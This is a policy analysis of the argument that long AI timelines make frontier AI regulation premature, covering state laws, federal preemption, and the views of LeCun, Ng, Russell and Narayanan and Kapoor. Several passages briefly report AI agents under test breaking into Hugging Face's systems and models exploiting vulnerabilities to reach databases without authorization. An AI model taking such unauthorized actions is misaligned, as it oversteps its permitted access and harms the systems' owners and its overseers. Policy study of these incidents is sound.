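# Long AI timelines as an argument against frontier AI regulation

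## What the argument says and which laws it is about

Frontier AI regulation is law that places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models in order to prevent catastrophe: mass casualties, very large economic damage, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Since 2024 legislators in several American states and in Congress have fought over such laws, and three states have enacted them. Opponents object on many grounds, among them cost, constitutional authority and competition with China. One objection is about time. On this view the AI that could cause a catastrophe lies so far ahead that nobody can yet write sensible rules for it. In steps, the argument runs:

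1. Powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work, is decades away.
2. Catastrophic-risk rules address only the dangers of powerful AI.
3. Rules that legislators write long before the thing they govern exists are useless or harmful.
4. So legislators should not adopt catastrophic-risk rules now.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps should accept the fourth, but the first step isn't enough on its own. Two legislators could agree that powerful AI will arrive in 2060 and still reject the argument. One who believes that models already on sale could help someone cause mass casualties will deny step 2 and want rules anyway. Another may accept step 2 but deny step 3, because she thinks three decades would be useful for training inspectors and finding out which reporting duties work.

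The conclusion can also be reached without step 1. Some opponents of regulation assume the opposite, that powerful AI is only years away, and argue that the United States is racing China to build it and could lose its lead if any rule slows American developers. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer made only the part of this argument about rivalry, warning Congress of profound consequences for geopolitical competitiveness and national security if it chose the wrong policy.

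### Timelines and the frontier

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. It is best expressed as a spread of probabilities over years, because a single date hides the fact that a forecaster whose middle estimate is 2050 may still give some chance to 2030. The stated level matters as much as the year, since two people who both answer "2040" may be predicting different events. Forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), superintelligence (AI well beyond people) and transformative AI (AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution). A long timeline puts powerful AI decades away, and a short one puts it only years away. The use of both labels has changed over time, and a forecast of 2040 that would have sounded early ten years ago now sounds late.

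"Frontier" is harder to define. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes frontier models as the few general-purpose models capable enough to threaten exceptional harm, on the order of mass deaths or a billion dollars in losses. Too broad a definition would needlessly regulate relatively benign models, while one that is too narrow would leave out dangerous ones. The American states have mostly defined the term by the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can measure before anyone knows what the model can do.

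### Three conclusions that people run together

"Do not regulate yet" can mean at least three things, and a long timeline supports them unequally.

The broadest position is that governments should pass no AI-specific rules at all. The numbered argument cannot support this, because some of those rules would cover AI that is already in use. Employers already screen job applicants with software, for example, so an opponent of a law on that software needs a reason other than long timelines. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank where Thierer is a senior fellow, comes fairly close to the broad position in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of state measures it objects to. The list includes New York's frontier safety law, but also Colorado's anti-bias law and Nevada's restrictions on AI in mental healthcare. However, Thierer's testimony urges Congress to write a national policy framework,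 so he is not asking for no AI law at all.

If the four steps succeed, they support the narrower conclusion that governments should not pass any catastrophic-risk rules *yet*. Someone who wants to wait should therefore explain what would end the wait.

The last is that governments should regulate present uses instead. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a paper for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Their argument is constitutional and does not depend on a forecast. A long timeline supports regulating present uses instead of frontier AI only if the two kinds of rule compete for attention, money or votes, because otherwise a legislature could pass both.

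### The state laws

The current dispute developed around California's SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit safety plans to the state attorney general, and keep the ability to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also covered companies that supply computing power for training and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

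Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting or given sensitive data. Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and cited more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous month. But he also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, so his position was not quite the prematurity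 argument.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers must publish frameworks describing how they handle catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the statutory threshold for catastrophe as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 kept a size test of the kind Newsom had faulted in 2024 but changed what developers must do. They now choose their own safety practices and disclose them, and public bodies check the claims.

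New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the work of Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. New York's act had originally differed widely from California's law in its definitions, obligations and penalties. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought the act into line with California's law. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes the core the two laws now share as published risk frameworks and incident reports to state officials.

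Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first of the three laws to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, civil penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028. The rest of the law, like New York's amended act, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

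All three statutes cover largely the same companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It finds the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those in the other two statutes.

These laws are modest compared with SB 1047, and they have drawn some unexpected support. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with how fast AI changes. His reason is very nearly step 3 of the prematurity argument, but he concludes that lawmakers should begin with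 disclosure rather than hold off.

The statutes also pose a problem for step 2. Their thresholds are based on computation, revenue, injuries and dollars. None requires a model to match skilled people at most mental work, so the duties can fall on companies with the models they have now. A defender of the argument could weaken step 2 to say that, whatever the thresholds, only powerful AI could really injure fifty people or do a billion dollars of damage. That may be right, but it is a claim about what current models can do, and a forecast for 2060 is not evidence for it. Recent evidence weighs against the claim without refuting it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, lists among the year's documented concerns that models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases.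 Such break-ins are serious but still some way short of mass injury.

California is already considering further AI rules. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in. The same week, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a state agency and a group of outside experts in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They propose that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown, though Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Most incident reports would be due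 within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

### The European delay and the proposed American ban

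The European Union's AI Act has "high-risk" duties for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and separate provisions for developers of the largest general-purpose models. The high-risk duties fall mainly on the companies that supply systems for those uses. European legislators postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay is therefore a poor precedent for opponents of frontier regulation, because it applies to rules on present uses, which some of them would prefer, rather than to the provisions for developers of the largest models.

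The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is at the opposite extreme from transparency laws. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a model review process in place. It would set penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, for companies. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. It has not become law.

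Their definition of superintelligence sets an unusually low bar. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is close to what this report calls powerful AI. Step 2 of the numbered argument therefore fits this ban fairly well, though it describes the state laws poorly. If powerful AI is decades away, the ban would have little to prohibit until then. The pause, however, would bind developers at once. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* bases the case for the pause on recent events, including the OpenAI incident, and not on a forecast.

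### Where federal preemption stands

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, has been the main threat to the state statutes since late 2025. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which instructed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. According to The Santa Clarita Valley Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026), the order's stated rationale was that American dominance in AI strengthens national and economic security and that excessive state regulation stifles innovation. This rationale does not depend on when powerful AI arrives.

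Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the other federal moves that followed. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts statutes like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. By then Colorado had replaced that act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on the suits against the original. None of the federal measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, maintains that neither the president nor the commission alone has the power to preempt state law.

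Congress does have that power, and the leading bill there is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A June draft proposed to preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the areas in which California, New York and Illinois have legislated. But the bill would also regulate frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a federal power to restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Its sponsors accept that catastrophic-risk rules should be written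 now, but they want the federal government to write them instead of the states.

On November 19 Trahan called for a "floor", which would leave state laws in force where they are more protective than the federal one. State officials have prepared for an outcome like this. All three frontier laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). A Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption at a Washington conference on December 1 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The question passes to a new House with a Democratic majority in January 2027, the month the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that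 has not passed by then.

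## The case that catastrophic-risk rules are premature

The best-known advocates of the prematurity argument, which holds that catastrophic-risk rules should wait, are the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start AMI Labs. Ng taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and Baidu, and now runs an investment fund and an online AI school. Scholarly versions of the argument are rare. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, names one exception, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, and draws the rest of the skeptics' case from popular media. LeCun and Ng have made their case in interviews, posts, a Senate statement and a few articles, and their claims sometimes change from one to the next.

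### Cats and jet airliners

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun told the Financial Times that regulating the leading models of the day would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. Today in the Markets, which reposted the interview, quotes him calling the debate on existential risk "very premature" until researchers have a design that can rival a cat at learning. He expanded on the jet comparison the next year in posts that Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces. It would have been hard to make long-haul jets safe before the turbojet existed, he wrote, and engineers later made them safe through decades of careful refinement, without a "magical recipe". He likewise expected machines to take years to become as smart as cats and more years to become as smart as people, with their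 builders making them safer at each stage. According to Benzinga, LeCun thought it too early to worry about an existential threat and even more premature to regulate one, since people design and build AI and it does not simply emerge like a natural phenomenon.

LeCun argues that nobody can regulate a machine they cannot describe, and that designers produce safety as they build. The history of aviation supports both claims, but not an absence of regulation. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, one year after LeCun's chosen date, and federal officials began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. They wrote rules for the propeller planes of the time and revised them as aircraft changed. When passenger jets arrived in the 1950s, inspectors already had the power to ground them.

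LeCun uses the cat to represent an understanding of the physical world. At a World Economic Forum session, he said that AI could pass the bar exam but no robot could do what a cat does. He explained that language is comparatively easy to predict because it consists of discrete symbols, and he said generative methods have also been very successful on DNA and proteins, which he put in the same class. This makes the cat a poor gauge of catastrophic risk. Malicious software and viral genomes also consist of discrete symbols, so a system could become dangerous in either field while understanding the physical world less well than a cat does.

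LeCun's 2026 statements give the technical reasons for his doubts. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview conducted by a Google executive, he lists three limits of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots:

- They learn by predicting every detail of their input. That works for text, where the next word comes from a finite list, but not for video, where most of the detail is unpredictable. A better system would discard such detail and make its predictions about an abstract summary of the scene.
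- They lack a "world model", meaning a component that takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts what will follow. A system with one could search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A pure language model produces its answer one piece at a time without any such search, although newer systems add a crude version by generating many answers and picking the best.
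- Experts correct them by supplying good answers to common questions, but the supply of uncommon questions is endless, and on those a system that had looked brilliant can produce nonsense.

Yann LeCun has "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks the field needs several conceptual breakthroughs first. In April, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path.

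One remark in the same lecture counts against LeCun's position on regulation. He said that almost none of the current agentic systems, which take actions as well as answer questions, can predict the results of what they do, and that this "might be dangerous". If so, some of the danger comes from what AI can't do, and it already exists. A legislator could accept everything LeCun says about the limits of language models and still conclude that companies should test their agents before releasing them.

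### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his famous comparison earlier, in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. He repeated the comparison at a conference the following year. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to committees studying the problem but did not want to sit on one. Ng was explaining his choice of research topic and did not mention law.

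Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading advocate of AI safety research, answered him in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argued that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading because it relies on the intuition that nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thought a closer analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

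This refutes the argument that we need not act yet because the danger is far away. It is a weaker answer to the other half of Ng's remark, that he could not see what useful work there was to do. Engineers can start working on a way to deflect an asteroid because they know its mass and orbit. For AI, Russell proposes that researchers abandon what he calls the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified, probably badly. But that is a research program, and it doesn't specify what a legislature should enact. Ng and Russell could both be right if scientists should start now and lawmakers should wait.

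Ng still expects a long wait. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports a February 2026 interview in which he put AGI, by which he means AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, decades away. Yet when he addressed the Senate in December 2023 he did not rely on distance at all. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, argued that extinction is improbable whenever powerful AI arrives. He broke the scenario into steps and gave each a probability over the next hundred years. The chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity is less than 1 in 1,000. The chance that other leading systems fail to notice and stop it is less than 1 in 100, and so is the chance that it acquires the means to kill everyone. Multiplied together:

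0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each of the three figures tenfold makes the product a thousand times larger, or 1 in 10,000. The multiplication is also valid only if each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Companies train their leading systems in similar ways, so if one has gone badly wrong, the others are less trustworthy than usual as safeguards, and 1 in 100 looks too low. Extinction is also not the relevant test for the state laws, which set a far lower bar for catastrophe. Ng discussed lesser disasters more briefly. He thought AI would help defenders more than attackers in finding software flaws, and that bioweapons would remain hard to build because laboratory work is hard.

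Ng also called for more government action in the statement than its reputation suggests. He wanted Congress to fund agencies to estimate the probability of each catastrophic scenario, and to require transparency from any company whose products reach a large audience. On that point he quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had said Congress should act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real", which is nearly the opposite of the argument that rules are premature.

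### Writing rules for an unknown machine

LeCun's comparison with jets implies that nobody can write good rules for a machine of unknown design. This is surely true of detailed technical standards. Just as an official in 1925 could not have specified how often to inspect turbine blades, an official today cannot specify tests for an architecture that LeCun's company is still trying to invent. People who are much less skeptical about AI see this difficulty too. Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* takes the view that existing law can adapt to today's language models, but that later systems might bring qualitatively different risks. It describes how this makes planning difficult, since rules that fit today's models might be useless for later systems.

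The difficulty is smaller for disclosure rules, which leave the choice of precautions to developers. California's experience supports this. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, and the group reported in June 2025. A California State Senate press release describes SB 53 as codifying commitments that AI companies had already made voluntarily. Legislators did not have to guess how a future machine would work. The computation thresholds in the three state laws also depend little on a system's design. A world model like the one LeCun wants to build could cross 10^26 operations as a language model can, although a much more efficient design would fall below the threshold.

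This claim depends more on the design being unfamiliar than on its being far off. An AI built by some surprising new method would be as hard to write rules for in 2029 as in 2060, while one that came from steady improvement of today's models would be easier, even if it arrived in 2060. The long timeline matters more to LeCun's next conclusion, that governments can safely wait for the design to appear. He expects years to pass between the first machine as clever as a cat and the first as clever as a person, and more years of deployment and adjustment after that. On those assumptions, legislators will have time to study a working system before it is dangerous. If the gap turned out to be a few months, the design would still be hard to regulate in advance, but governments that waited for it would have no rules in place when they needed them.

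LeCun's argument also applies only to rules meant to prevent catastrophe. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* criticized him in 2023 for ignoring bias and disinformation, which AI was already producing. His comparisons to cats and jets are not reasons to oppose laws against those harms.

### The burden on today's models

Most of the opposition to SB 1047 concerned the burden it would place on AI developers in 2024. Ng's main complaint, in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter to his readers, was that a developer could be held liable if someone else used its model to cause, for example, $500 million of damage. He argued that no developer could prevent this. Users regularly get around the safeguards of even the best-protected models, and anyone who downloads an open model, which the public is free to copy and alter, can train the safeguards away. He compared the developer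 to the maker of an electric motor, which might end up in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that holding motor makers liable for bombs would also put an end to blenders.

That August, while the bill was on its way to the governor, Ng argued in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He gave the Senate's vote against non-consensual deepfake pornography as a good example. He also predicted that vague requirements would force developers to hire "armies of lawyers", which a large company can afford and an open-source project cannot. He argued that having fewer open models would reduce safety, because academic researchers rely on them to find flaws. LeCun was more dramatic, asking in June whether the bill would mean the end of California's technology industry (quoted in The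 Nation, 2024).

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the bill asked for very little. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2024), an opinion article that Senator Scott Wiener's office helped to place, he wrote that it required developers to assess their own risks and carry out basic safety tests. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so startups had little to fear, and it largely repeated promises that the leading companies had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The developer of an open model had to be able to shut down only the copies it still controlled. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) accused opponents of misdescribing that shutdown duty, the bill's perjury provision and the range of developers it covered.

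Bengio is right about the size of the companies involved, but he doesn't fully answer Ng on open models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that the bill also covered modified versions that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, and that it required developers to exercise "reasonable care" against causing or enabling critical harm. It is unclear how much care is reasonable when strangers can remove every safeguard. Bengio wrote that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He thought the burden was justified because nobody can recall an open model after its release, and he cited one that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale. Ng agrees with him that the burden exists, but not that the danger justifies it.

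Some critics of SB 1047 worried more about what the bill might lead to than about what it required. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* replied that one could use the same slippery-slope argument against any AI regulation.

Ng's distinction between technology and applications has held up less well than his point about liability. In his Senate statement, he classed an AI system that a company is still testing in its own data center, with no outside users, as technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application only when someone builds a product from it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still being tested at OpenAI, so they were not yet an application by Ng's definition. If legislators had regulated only applications, only the ordinary law on hacking would have covered the agents.

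None of these objections depends on a long timeline. Compliance costs the same whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2070, and people who make no forecast object in similar terms. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering tests of new models before release, Ion Stoica, chairman of the software company Databricks, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the approach "focuses on the wrong target". A long timeline does strengthen the objections, because a costly rule is harder to defend if the disaster it guards against is fifty years off.

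The latest bill to face this criticism is Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Writing in Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen pointed out that the bill bans more than superintelligence. It would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. But the sponsors say in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already developed. He adds that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, which Casar says he wants to ban, and that its criminal penalties would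 cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

The objection is much more convincing here than it was against SB 1047, since "could lead to" has no obvious limit and the penalty is prison. It also doesn't depend on powerful AI being far away. Schlangen cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. His argument relies on today's AI being impressive, because the more AI can do, the more of it the bill would ban.

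### Who gains from the rules

LeCun and Ng also suspect that fear of distant AI helps large companies that want the government to restrict their competitors, a problem economists call regulatory capture. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that LeCun, in the 2023 interview, accused companies calling for regulation of having a "superiority complex" and believing only they could be trusted with AI. Ng told the Senate that big firms were promoting fear to win licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He suspected similar self-interest in non-profits that raise money to fight dangers he considers imaginary and in people who earn speaking fees by describing them.

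The large companies did not behave as this theory predicts when SB 1047 was proposed. According to Fortune (2024), the bill's critics included many big technology companies, along with venture capitalists, startups and open-source groups. OpenAI also opposed it, saying that regulation belonged at the federal level. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2024) called the companies' lobbying against the bill "furious" in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*. This does not refute the theory altogether, since a company might welcome a licensing system that keeps rivals out and still fight a bill that exposes it to lawsuits. But it shows that opponents of regulation cannot assume the big developers want any given frontier rule. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed also seem poorly suited to shutting out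 smaller rivals, since their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026), LeCun more recently advised people not to listen to chief executives, because they have a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. He added that AI was "still not very good at reasoning", that researchers had long been too optimistic about human-level machines, and that talk of extinction was "extremely destructive" because it was making some high school students depressed. This accusation differs from regulatory capture, because an executive can exaggerate a product's power to impress customers without wanting any regulation. The two accusations overlap in the case of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that because Amodei warns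 of extreme danger and then proposes timid policies, it is too easy to dismiss him as a businessman trying to shape regulation in his favor. However, timid policies such as his, which start with transparency, are also a poor way to shut out competitors.

One can judge whether a rule favors large firms without forecasting when powerful AI will arrive. The broader charge, that fear of AI is a commercial product, assumes that the fear is unfounded. If powerful AI were close and dangerous, a company could profit from saying so and still be correct. People who dismiss the fear also have commercial interests. Meta was building its AI strategy on open models when LeCun defended them, and Ng manages a fund that invests in AI. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that LeCun's new company, which is based on the conviction that language models will never reason like people, has raised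 $1.03 billion. LeCun has at least been consistent on jobs. In a post attacking Amodei's forecasts, he told readers to ignore Amodei, Sam Altman, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun himself.

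## The case that AI will change society slowly

LeCun and Ng argue from the limits of the technology. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think AI will take decades to change society, even if it keeps improving quickly. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

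The title has also caused confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people can govern AI much as they have governed other powerful technologies, without treating it as a new species that will decide its own future. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't calling AI minor. They present slow change as the median outcome and give no probabilities for it.

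### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

A new AI method has no effect on the economy until someone builds a product around it. People then have to learn to use the product, and organizations may have to reorganize their work or legislatures may have to change the law before it makes much difference. Narayanan's conference talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its title with the essay, illustrates these four stages with programming. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption is individuals making simple apps with it. The last stage, adaptation, might bring extreme personalization, presumably software made to order for each user. A breakthrough in the first stage does not remove the obstacles to diffusion, the spread of the technology through the later stages.

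Reliability is the main obstacle to turning a method into a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because mistakes on public roads can kill people, which meant developers could expand testing only a little at a time. Other products face milder versions of the same problem. Much of what a company's staff know is also unwritten, so a model can't learn it by reading.

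Early adoption of AI depends on people's habits. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried them on any given day, even though hundreds of millions of people had access to these better models.

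Adaptation is slower still. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came once owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers to match.

Organizations are especially cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about fifty uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or file an insurance claim. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. The medical software firm Epic tried something more complex, a tool to predict sepsis, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Epic had trained the tool on records that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting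 what doctors already knew.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation causes some of this slowness. They cite the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices as one reason to expect AI to spread slowly in medicine. An opponent of AI rules who relies on their forecast is therefore assuming that some existing rules will stay in place, though these rules govern particular uses of AI and not frontier models.

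### Why test scores mislead

If diffusion is this slow, impressive test results are poor evidence that the economy is about to change. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam mostly tests remembering and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well, and covers little of a lawyer's daily work.

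Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, work best with questions that have clear right answers. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade, whereas two good lawyers may disagree about how to draft a filing. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most are therefore the hardest to test. Forecasts can have the same problem. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies that give professionals an AI tool and measure how much it helps them. When they wrote, such studies generally found modest benefits.

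A year later, the economic part of their case was holding up. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about much else, noted in May 2026 that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable (Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*).

### A forecast about effects

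None of this requires AI itself to stop improving. When many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor told their new readers that they might have misunderstood it. They expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing fast, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organization called STABL in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to continue improving quickly.

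Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects on the economy and society will take decades. The prematurity argument starts from a different premise, that powerful AI itself is decades away. Anyone who cites them to show that dangerous capabilities are far off has misread them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have some doubts about AI's capabilities. They think "superintelligence" as usually described is incoherent, because the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These are bold predictions, and some may fail. But the two say their argument for slow effects would apply even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit.

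### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advise governments to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They would put most defenses outside the model, and they use phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee by email into giving up a password, to explain why. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a thief. An email filter can look for suspicious patterns in the message, and it works just as well if the thief wrote it without AI. To defend against biological weapons, they would similarly control the purchase of dangerous materials and equipment.

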